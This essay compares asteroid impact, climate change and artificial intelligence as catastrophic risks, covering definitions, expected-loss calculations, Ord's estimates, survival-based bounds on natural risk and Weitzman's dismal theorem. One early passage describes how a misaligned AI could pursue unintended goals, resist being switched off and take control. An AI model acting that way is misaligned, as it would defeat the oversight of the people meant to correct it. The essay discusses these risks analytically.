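# Ranking asteroid impact, climate change and artificial intelligence as catastrophic risks

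## The three risks and what a ranking compares

Asteroid impact, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) could each do lasting damage to human civilisation, but they have little else in common. Impacts come from outside the planet and have happened many times. Warming comes mostly from burning fossil fuels and is already under way. An AI catastrophe would come from a technology that companies are still developing. Even so, a 2022 US law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, lists impacts, sudden and severe climate change and "emerging technologies" together as examples of global catastrophic and existential threats.

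Governments and donors have limited money and attention, so they have to decide which of the three risks to prioritize. People who have tried to rank them disagree widely. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely each disaster is, but much of the disagreement arises because they are comparing different things. Some compare the chance of a disaster, while others compare the harm it would do or the good that more money would do.

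### How each hazard could become a catastrophe

An asteroid arrives at many kilometres a second, and on impact its energy turns into a blast wave, a pulse of heat and a spray of broken rock. The damage depends mainly on the asteroid's diameter. Mass grows with the cube of the width, so at the same speed and density an object ten times as wide carries a thousand times the energy. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US government by the research institute RAND, matches a diameter of about 30 metres to the devastation of a city, 300 metres to that of a country and 3,000 metres to devastation across the globe. The main danger from the largest objects is that fine dust and soot from fires can spread through the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for months or years. Harvests would then fail even on continents that the blast never touched,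 and most of the victims would starve. It is uncertain how wide an object would have to be to end civilisation. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours gives a kilometre-wide asteroid some chance of doing so, but adds that others think an object of that size is too small to cause extinction.

Harm from climate change builds up over time as greenhouse gases trap heat, causing deadly heat, poorer harvests, scarcer water, and rising seas that flood coastal land and infrastructure. Tipping points and conflict could make the total harm much worse than these effects combined. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which some part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, goes on changing even if the warming stops. Conflict could follow if shortages and mass migration set states against each other or bring governments down. Willis and colleagues regard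 2°C of warming as catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world as a whole, and see potential for larger-scale catastrophe above 4°C. 80,000 Hours think it unlikely that even 13°C would kill everyone directly, and they worry more that a destabilised world would be more likely to fight a nuclear war.

AI could lead to catastrophe by at least three routes. The first is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, with no malice involved. Developers train modern systems towards measurable targets rather than writing their goals by hand, so a system may learn a goal that matches the target in training but departs from it later. A capable system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. The second route is misuse. A small group could use powerful AI to seize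 control of a country or the world, or to build weapons it could not otherwise make. Willis and colleagues stress that AI can in this way amplify older dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. The third route is a gradual loss of control. Competition pushes firms and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and although each step looks sensible at the time, people end up unable to take control back. This could take decades, without any single event that people would recognise as the catastrophe.

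### Global catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is, in the wording of the U.S. Code, the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The same statute limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction.

Philosophers use "existential" more broadly. Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, counts any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* likewise refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and two futures in which people survive. In one, civilisation collapses and the survivors can never rebuild it, perhaps because the environment is too damaged. In the other, often called lock-in, the world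 falls permanently under a regime such as a global totalitarian state.

The choice between these definitions changes the ranking. Suppose AI systems come to hold all effective power, while eight billion people live on in comfort but have no say in what happens next. Under the US statute that outcome is not existential, because humanity has not gone extinct. Bostrom and Ord would count it if it could never be reversed, and Bostrom lists a "badly programmed" superintelligence among his examples of disasters that need not involve extinction. Now suppose warming kills several hundred million people and breaks up a number of states, but the survivors recover over two or three centuries. That is a global catastrophe, but it is not existential under either definition. Counting only extinction therefore tends to lower the figure for AI, and counting only existential outcomes, under either definition,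 leaves out most of the harm that climate scientists expect.

Definitions of "catastrophic" can have a similar effect, excluding a hazard because it is slow, however many people it kills. Willis and colleagues discuss a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction that sets a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets it, but taken literally, so does heart disease, which kills more than 20 million people a year. Willis and colleagues infer that the definition must be meant for new and sudden events, and note that it would then seem to exclude slow processes such as climate change.

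Even with an agreed definition, it is hard to predict whether a disaster would meet it. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that extinction would be permanent, which is true by definition, and only medium confidence in current knowledge of recovery from catastrophes short of collapse. They have low confidence about whether a catastrophe would lead to collapse, and whether collapse would lead to recovery or extinction. A collapsed society might lose the means to deflect the next asteroid, or its survivors might be unable to manage the nuclear materials and pathogens they inherited. It might also recover, as many societies have before.

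The broad definition also has critics. *Democratising Risk* objects to a school of thought that links existential risk to the enormous value a technologically advanced future could hold, because accepting that school's definition means accepting a disputed moral theory. The essay *Existential risk is badly named* makes a milder objection. It argues that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, while the case for preventing other losses of potential depends more on which view one takes.

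### Expected loss

The usual way to put a rare disaster and a likely one on the same scale is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Where a hazard has several possible outcomes, the products are added:

expected loss = (probability of outcome 1 × harm of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × harm of outcome 2) + …

For impacts, the sum covers asteroids of every size, from small ones that hit fairly often to huge ones that hit extremely rarely. For climate change, it covers different degrees of warming.

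In a simple example, 80,000 Hours assumes a world of 10 billion people and a 3 per cent chance, from all hazards combined, that humanity dies out within a century. The expected loss is 0.03 × 10 billion, or 300 million deaths. A 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills one billion people adds 100 million expected deaths.

Calculating such a figure involves several choices. The probabilities must all cover the same period, such as a year or a century. The harms must be in a single unit, and the ranking can depend on whether that unit is deaths, dollars or years of healthy life. For AI and climate change, the relevant quantity is the harm minus the benefits of AI and fossil fuels, which people would lose if they gave them up. An asteroid impact has no benefits to subtract. Expected loss also treats a certain loss of 300 million lives as equal to a 3 per cent chance of losing all 10 billion.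 Many philosophers reject this equivalence because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

### The largest risk and the next dollar

Even if everyone agreed on the three expected losses, the donor's question would still be open, because the size of a risk does not determine how much of it a given sum can remove. The donor needs to know the marginal value of money, which is the good done by the next dollar. This can differ greatly from the good done by the average dollar so far.

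80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing and notes that very few institutes work on its causes. But many scientists doubt that much progress is possible, which counts heavily against spending on it now. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, and for that reason governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so a new donor may find little left to do.

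A common method for estimating marginal value multiplies three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to an EA Forum entry on the method (the forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014, with each factor as a ratio:

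importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

In the product, "% of the problem solved" appears once below the line and once above it, and cancels. So does "% increase in resources". What remains is

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar

which is the marginal value. Neglectedness is simply a way of expressing the size of the present budget: an extra dollar is a large percentage of a small budget and a tiny percentage of a large one. The three factors have no value of their own. As the essay *Evaluation frameworks* insists, they serve only as a proxy for the true marginal impact.

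An invented example shows how the result can reverse a ranking by size. Risk A has an expected loss of 100 units, and the next million dollars would remove 0.01 per cent of it, or 0.01 units. Risk B has an expected loss of 1 unit, and the same million would remove 5 per cent of it, or 0.05 units. The money would do five times as much good if it went to B, even though A is a hundred times larger. If A already receives $10 billion and B $20 million, the three factors could produce those figures as follows.

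| Invented example | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100 | 1 |
| Importance: gain for each 1% of the risk removed | 1 | 0.01 |
| Tractability: share of the risk removed by a 1% rise in the budget | 1% | 1% |
| Neglectedness: rise in the budget from $1 million more | 0.01% | 5% |
| Gain from the next $1 million | 0.01 | 0.05 |

B would lose its lead as its budget grew. Suppose each 1 per cent rise in the budget removes about 1 per cent of the remaining risk. When B's budget reaches $50 million, its expected loss has fallen to 0.4. Another million is then a 2 per cent rise, which reduces the expected loss by 0.008. That is less than the same million would achieve on A, so it should go to A. The answer to "which risk should get more money?" therefore depends on how much is already being spent.

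The method is hard to apply. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it means predicting how much of a problem would disappear if the effort on it doubled. 80,000 Hours also warn that a narrowly defined problem, such as malaria, tends to score better than a broad one, such as global health. A search for undiscovered asteroids has the same advantage over climate change as a whole. Much useful effort is also indirect. Companies that want reliable products contribute to AI safety, and firms that sell cheap solar panels help cut emissions, though neither may be trying to prevent a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours don't count such work when they score neglectedness, and account for it by lowering the tractability score instead. *Against neglectedness* argues that their approach gives neglectedness too much weight in any case.

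These choices have led to four positions. Some people put AI first, and others climate change. A third group would judge spending on each risk by its own costs and benefits and fund whatever passes, while a fourth doubts that the three risks can be ranked together. They disagree on five points: how likely a catastrophic asteroid impact and extreme warming are; how likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether that estimate can be compared with the other two; whether extinction counts for more than other disasters; what more money would achieve; and how much timing and the risks' effects on one another should change the order.

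## The case for putting AI first

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that humanity has about a 1 in 6 chance of suffering an existential catastrophe within a century, with more than half of that risk coming from AI. His table, reprinted by 80,000 Hours, lists the chance as about 1 in 10 for "unaligned" (misaligned) AI, 1 in 1,000 for climate change, and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets together. Engineered pandemics, at about 1 in 30, are the only other specific hazard with an estimate close to AI's.

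Since Ord counts only losses from which humanity never recovers, his climate figure is no guide to how much harm warming will do.

The argument for worrying about AI starts by comparing humans with other animals. 80,000 Hours point out that people are physically much weaker than chimpanzees but control the world because they are more intelligent. If developers build systems much more intelligent than people, control could pass to those systems. People would find it hard to predict what the systems would do with that control, and might be unable to take it back.

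### Where the estimates come from

Ord has good evidence for the low risk estimates in his table, because natural hazards have left a long record. He has much less evidence for the high ones. No AI system has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so his 1 in 10 estimate for AI is a personal judgement.

One way to estimate the risk from AI is to multiply the chance that human-level AI arrives by the chance that it then goes disastrously wrong. 80,000 Hours did this using a 2017 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median estimates implied a 75 per cent chance of human-level AI by the end of the century, and they gave a 5 per cent chance that the result would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 4 per cent, a figure based entirely on the researchers' opinions.

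Ord asks readers not to treat his figures as objective or precise. He means them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. The factor of three probably comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which on a logarithmic scale changes a number by at most a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an otherwise admiring essay, calls a factor-of-three margin of error surprisingly confident and half-jokingly suggests that the estimates could be off by a factor of ten to fifty. If Ord's AI figure is three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, AI is still about eleven times as likely as climate change to end in existential catastrophe. If each is off by a factor of ten in the same directions, the two risks are equal at 1 in 100. AI's lead over asteroids is much more secure,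 since AI would still be a thousand times as likely to cause existential catastrophe after errors of that size. The essay also observes that the error for AI is lopsided, because an estimate of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low.

Ord also does not say whether his 1 in 10 covers every kind of AI catastrophe. He concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, which he considers the most plausible danger, but he mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as well. If he left those two out, his estimate for all AI catastrophes together would be higher.

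Ord gave no new estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, because his old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. But he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the four standard scenarios, the basis for many of the direst predictions, and were heading for somewhere between the lowest two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The old range was 1.5–4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. The new one is 2.5–4°C, and the IPCC thinks it 95 per cent likely that the true value is below 5°C. In Ord's view, people made the world safer by emitting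 less than they otherwise would have, while the narrower range is evidence that the danger had been smaller all along.

He saw "no clear direction for the overall risk" from AI. Leading developers had moved from game-playing systems, trained to beat an opponent, to language models, which are not inherently agents and which learn a great deal about human values from the text they train on. He expected that people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents. Developers have since done so, which makes it less reassuring today that the models are not inherently agents. He also worried that the largest technology companies were now racing one another, but saw governments' new interest in regulation as a counterweight.

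### Why natural risks must be small

Humanity has faced the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars for as long as it has existed. If such events were likely to cause human extinction in any given century, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn this thought into a number. They assume that the chance of extinction from natural causes is a constant *r* per year. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then

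P(survive *t* years) = e^(−*rt*)

Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If *r* were 1 in 87,000, the exponent would be −200,000 ÷ 87,000, or about −2.3, and e^(−2.3) is about 0.10. Humanity would have had only a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long. If *r* were 1 in 14,000, the exponent would be about −14.3 and the chance less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. (The 10 per cent is the chance of the survival record given that rate. The chance of the rate given the record is a different quantity, and depends also on how plausible the rate was to begin with.)

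The method covers all natural causes together, including any that scientists have yet to discover, so nobody has to list the hazards. The limit gets tighter if one starts counting earlier, from older human fossils found in Morocco or from the first members of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the survival record | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving | The same risk per century | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
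|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils, 315,000 years ago | 1 in 137,000 | about 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the weakest limit, 1 in 14,000 a year or about 1 in 140 a century, is far below Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI. A natural risk of 1 in 870 per century would be slightly above his 1 in 1,000 for climate change, so 200,000 years of survival are not quite enough to rank all natural hazards below climate change. The two-million-year record is long enough, and its limit is close to Ord's own total for natural risks, 1 in 10,000.

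Survivorship bias might weaken the argument. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can date its own fossils, so people were bound to find a fairly long record of survival. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, any species able to do this calculation would have survived at least that long, however dangerous those years had been. A record of 200,000 years would then provide almost no evidence about the risk.

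Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several versions of this problem. In the simplest, the ability to do science arises by chance, with the same probability every year. However small that probability is, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, because a species facing a high extinction rate must develop science quickly or not at all, and the few that succeed have short histories. With a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, those histories would typically be about 1,000 years long. The bias becomes severe only if early science is almost impossible, as in the example with the fixed timetable. Snyder-Beattie's team considers that implausible. Some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so human development does not seem to follow a fixed timetable.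 Other mammals provide a further check, since their survival does not affect whether humans can do science. Even the higher estimates from fossils put the yearly extinction risk of a typical mammal species at about 1 in 560,000.

The calculation works only for dangers that were at least as great in the past as they are now, so it does not apply to new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, so the same 10 per cent test excludes only yearly extinction risks above about 3 per cent. An AI system able to overpower humanity has no record, so the test cannot exclude any level of risk from it.

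But the lack of an upper limit is not evidence that the risk is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made extinction risks probably exceed natural ones, though they admit that this judgement relies far more on speculation. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times their near-certain upper limit for natural causes. The example makes it plausible that technology can be more dangerous than nature, but it does not estimate the risk from AI.

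### An earlier comparison

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) put probabilities on all three risks in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, five years before Ord's book. They wrote it for the Global Challenges Foundation, which campaigns for international action on such dangers. They looked for two probabilities for each risk. The first is the chance of an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The second is the chance of crossing an "infinite threshold", meaning a disaster big enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact.

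| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe | Pamlin and Armstrong: infinite impact | Pamlin and Armstrong: infinite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% (200 years) | 5% (200 years) |
| Asteroids (Ord: and comets) | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 0.01% |

The figures are for 100 years except where the table gives 200. Pamlin and Armstrong used the longer period for climate change because an emission takes decades or more to have its full effects.

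The two sources nearly agree on asteroids, for which there are many published estimates with transparent methods. They differ more on climate. Spread evenly over two centuries, Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01 per cent comes to 0.005 per cent per century, a twentieth of Ord's figure. Pamlin and Armstrong had plenty of physical data but few probabilities to draw on, because climate researchers tend to publish scenarios instead. Most studies also leave out possibilities, such as a rapid release of methane, that could lead to the worst outcomes.

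They thought less was known about AI than about any other risk. The only estimates they found came from a small group of people, many of whom had what they call "a passion for AI". They gave the same range in both columns because most experts assumed that an AI capable of crossing the threshold would probably cause an infinite impact. They describe all their numbers as placeholders for better ones.

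The top of their AI range matches Ord's estimate, but the bottom is zero, which would put AI last. In the threshold column, climate change falls inside the AI range, so either risk could rank higher. Their figures put AI first only for someone who already favours the upper part of the range. The figures are also not a fully independent check on Ord's estimate, since he and Stuart Armstrong both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

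### Who acts on this ranking

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) replaced separate categories with something closer to a single ranking. The new list, which Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January, puts power-seeking AI systems first, followed by extreme concentrations of power and engineered pandemics. Next come a group of emerging challenges, mostly connected with AI, and then great-power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering and global health. Climate change is ninth and last, and asteroids are not on the main list. Around the time *The Precipice* appeared, the charity recommended seven problems, and extreme climate change was fourth.

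Climate change, in ninth place, still ranks above the many problems that did not make the list, and 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in some ways. In April 2025, the organization decided to focus on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to that transition, so climate change's low ranking is based mainly on older research.

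They also draw on a fairly small circle. Ord has been one of their trustees, and they list the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among the organisations whose research and advice they use. They acknowledge a selection effect in the field's estimates, since people who study existential risks presumably chose to do so because they already thought them important. Agreement within this circle is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently.

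In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The statement names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable importance and does not mention climate change. It gives only limited support for ranking AI first, because it places AI beside other dangers rather than above them and offers pandemics and nuclear war only as examples.

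### Which premises carry the conclusion

The case for putting AI first depends mostly on the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the world has 10 billion people and every existential catastrophe kills everyone, which is a more pessimistic assumption than Ord's, his figures imply about a billion expected deaths from AI among people alive at the time, 10 million from climate change and 10,000 from impacts. Climate change will also kill people without ending civilisation, and 80,000 Hours expect "many millions of avoidable deaths" from it in the coming decades. Expected deaths from AI are still far higher, even without counting future generations. But if the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, its expected deaths fall to 10 million and no longer exceed those from climate change.

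80,000 Hours reach a similar view of their own list. AI and biological risks would plausibly remain at the top if they cared only about humans alive today but still expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030. AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up, if they gave up both their views on AGI and their emphasis on existential risk and future generations.

Giving extra weight to extinction strengthens the case for ranking AI above climate change, but not above asteroids. Counting future generations multiplies the loss from any extinction by the same enormous factor. This leaves the order of existential risks unchanged and makes harm that civilisation would survive small by comparison. Since most of the expected harm from warming is survivable in this sense, someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000 could still rank AI first on this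 ground.

The remaining premise is that AI risk is neglected. 80,000 Hours count fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working to reduce the risks of AI, far fewer than work on climate change. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. Neglect favours AI only if extra work would reduce the risk, which is uncertain. 80,000 Hours say they are relatively open to listing problems where it is unclear what to do, or even whether the work has much effect, because they care about its expected value. A donor who wants more confidence of making a difference could accept Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and still give to something else.

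## The case for putting climate change first

Few writers have compared asteroids, climate change and AI directly and put climate change first. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman did so in *Climate Shock* (2015), which considers eight possible causes of a planetary catastrophe: climate change, asteroids, biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, pandemics, robots and "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might swallow the Earth.

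They would prefer not to rank these risks. Ideally, society would compare the expected loss from each disaster with the cost of acting, and act whenever the loss is greater. They rank the risks because each may have extreme outcomes that nobody can quantify, and those outcomes could matter more than everything an ordinary cost-benefit analysis includes.

### Wagner and Weitzman's four criteria

The first consideration is historical precedent, which only asteroids and climate change have. An asteroid caused the mass extinction that wiped out the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. The air last held as much carbon dioxide as it does today a little over three million years ago, when seas stood up to 20 metres higher and camels lived in the high Arctic. This warm period is a less grim precedent than the asteroid. It is evidence of a very different coastline, but it provides little evidence of whether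 a civilisation could cope with the change.

Wagner and Weitzman then drop asteroids from the ranking because they think the problem can be solved, and they recommend paying to solve it. They cite a National Academy study that estimated that ten years of research, leading up to a real test of a deflection technology, would cost $2–3 billion.

The second criterion is probability. Physicists' upper limits for a strangelet disaster range from 0.0000002 to 0.002 per cent. Wagner and Weitzman give no figure for robots taking over the world, saying only that it has never happened and that if they had to name a probability, it would be "very, very small". For climate change, they estimate about a 10 per cent chance that the path the world was then on would eventually lead to more than 6°C of warming, which they think few people would hesitate to call a planetary catastrophe.

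Third, Wagner and Weitzman compare what society is doing about each risk with what it needs to do. The United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military, intelligence and security services, whose job includes preventing nuclear terrorism. Better protection against pandemics would probably cost a small fraction of national income. They saw nothing close to that effort in US climate policy, though they admit they are not experts on the other risks.

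The last criterion is how worried the experts are. The best biotechnologists seem less worried than the public about genetically modified crops, while the best climate scientists seem more worried than the public about warming. Some of these climate scientists had even started to study geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming. Wagner and Weitzman conclude that climate change may have the highest product of probability and magnitude of any problem.

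Their judgement on asteroids has held up well. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, and measurably shortened its orbit.

Their 10 per cent figure for extreme warming now looks too high. Eventual warming is roughly the climate sensitivity multiplied by the number of times greenhouse gas concentrations have doubled since pre-industrial times. At 700 parts per million (ppm), two and a half times the pre-industrial 280, concentrations have doubled about 1.3 times, so a sensitivity of 4.5°C is enough to produce 6°C of warming. At 560 ppm, a single doubling, the same warming would require a sensitivity of 6°C. Warming of 6°C has become less likely since the book appeared because, as Ord noted in 2024, the estimated range for climate sensitivity has narrowed and expected emissions have fallen.

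Wagner and Weitzman's treatment of AI has aged worst. They dismissed the risk because it had no precedent, which is weak evidence that a new technology is safe. They did so before reaching the third and fourth criteria, so they never compared AI with climate change on either. AI would do much better on both today, because many AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and few people work on reducing that risk.

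The 10 per cent figure is also compatible with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change, because it measures the chance of warming above 6°C and his measures the chance of an existential catastrophe. If warming above 6°C had a 10 per cent chance, and 1 in 100 such worlds never recovered, the chance of an existential catastrophe by that route would be 1 in 1,000. Wagner and Weitzman rank climate change first partly because they count disasters that humanity would survive.

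### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) developed a mathematical argument for taking extreme warming seriously in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Its central result, which he called the "dismal theorem", combines uncertainty about how bad things could get with a strong aversion to ruin.

The uncertainty matters because very different probabilities for extreme outcomes can fit the same evidence about ordinary ones. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrates this with two distributions for climate sensitivity that both give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C.

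| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat-tailed (Pareto) distribution | Thin-tailed (normal) distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

Weitzman argues that the tail should be fat because scientists do not know how wide the distribution is. If warming followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, of known width, extreme warming would be extremely rare. But scientists have to estimate the width from a limited number of studies, so they should average over many bell curves of different widths. The wide curves account for nearly all the extreme outcomes, and they give the average a fat tail even though no individual curve has one.

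In his model, the average is a Student's t-distribution. If *n* is the number of observations and *k* measures how much people knew beforehand, the probability density of an extreme outcome of size *y* shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 ÷ *y*^(*n*+*k*)

More research raises *n* and thins the tail, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists call this benefit marginal utility, and Weitzman uses a standard formula for it, *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption relative to today's level and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99 per cent of it. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

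Weitzman applies the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption. A loss of size *y* on that scale cuts consumption to e^(−*y*), so marginal utility rises to e^(η*y*). Expected marginal utility is the sum of these values over all *y*, each weighted by its probability. The sum is infinite because marginal utility grows exponentially with *y*, which eventually outpaces the fall in probability as a power of *y*. Taken literally, this result implies that society should be willing to sacrifice nearly all its income to reduce the risk.

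Weitzman does not take this literally. He sets a minimum level of consumption, which he links to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. For an individual, the value of a statistical life is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. He calls the equivalent for the whole of civilisation λ (lambda) and supposes it might be 1,000 or more. Strictly, the theorem is that expected marginal utility rises without limit as λ does, however much evidence people have collected.

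Weitzman calculates that people would give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life, if λ is 1,000 and η is 2. The figure falls to 33 per cent if λ is 100, and nobody knows the right value of λ.

### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution is important, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) uses a simplified version to show that a fat tail is not enough by itself to make expected utility infinite. Nordhaus assumes that the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to *C*^*k*, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. (This *k* is different from Weitzman's.) Expected utility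 is finite whenever *k* is greater than η − 2. For example, it is finite if η is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite if η is 3.5 and *k* is 1.

Nordhaus also objects to unlimited aversion to ruin. He imagines a killer asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility function, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. He then checks the evidence for fat tails. Records of ancient climates set a high but secure upper limit on climate sensitivity, and the economic disasters in two historical databases don't have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply.

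He also objects that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss can guide policy only if some action would change it. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, for example, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that marginal utility should be very large when consumption is close to zero, but not that it should be infinite. Once marginal utility has an upper limit, the result is no longer infinite, and a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one.

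Pindyck's simple model provides a check on this. In the model, warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + *T*) of its normal level, and the thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions both give about a 10 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. With η = 2, his formulas produce the following values for expected marginal utility, where 1 is the value without warming.

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption lost at that point | Thin tail | Fat tail |
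|---|---|---|---|
| 7°C | 88% | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | – | 13 | infinite |

Pindyck is right that a limit on marginal utility removes the infinity, and with the limit at 7°C the thin tail gives the higher value. But the table also supports Weitzman. Moving the limit from 7°C to 20°C doubles the fat-tailed value but hardly changes the thin-tailed one. An economist who used the fat tail would have to decide whether marginal utility stops rising after a loss of 88 per cent or 95 per cent of consumption, and there is no evidence to settle this.

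Weitzman based his defence mainly on this sensitivity and described the argument over infinity as a side show. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he adds that Nordhaus's own work used the same kind of utility function. If that function gives absurd results for extreme outcomes, Nordhaus's conclusions about climate policy may also be unreliable for those outcomes.

The assumed damage from extreme heat matters as much as the shape of the tail. In the version of Nordhaus's DICE model that Weitzman examined, 10°C of warming reduces world output by only 19 per cent. If that happened in 200 years, after 2 per cent annual growth, people would still be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times. Weitzman contrasts this with a study by Sherwood and Huber, which found that with 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year,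 the heat would kill a person after about six hours of exposure. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never meant his formula to cover such temperatures, but any model that covers the tail has to assume some level of damage there.

### Does the theorem single out climate change?

Weitzman's 2009 paper lists asteroids and "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes. He thinks climate change is more worrying, but admits that this may be "little more than raw intuition". He explains his reasons for only two of the alternatives, genetically modified crops and asteroids. Natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations, so modified crops are unlikely to overrun the wild. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so the probability of a large impact is small and almost known. He puts the chance of more than 20°C of warming within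 about two centuries at very roughly 1 per cent, which is thousands of times the chance, over the same period, of an impact so large that it occurs once in 100 million years.

In Weitzman's theorem, *n* + *k* is high for asteroids, low for climate change, and would be lower still for AI. Climate scientists have 800,000 years of measurements from ice cores, 22 studies of climate sensitivity that Weitzman could average, and well-tested physics. There is no comparable record of systems more intelligent than people. Weitzman never explains why runaway computers should worry us less than climate change, and by his own reasoning our lack of experience with them is a reason for more caution.

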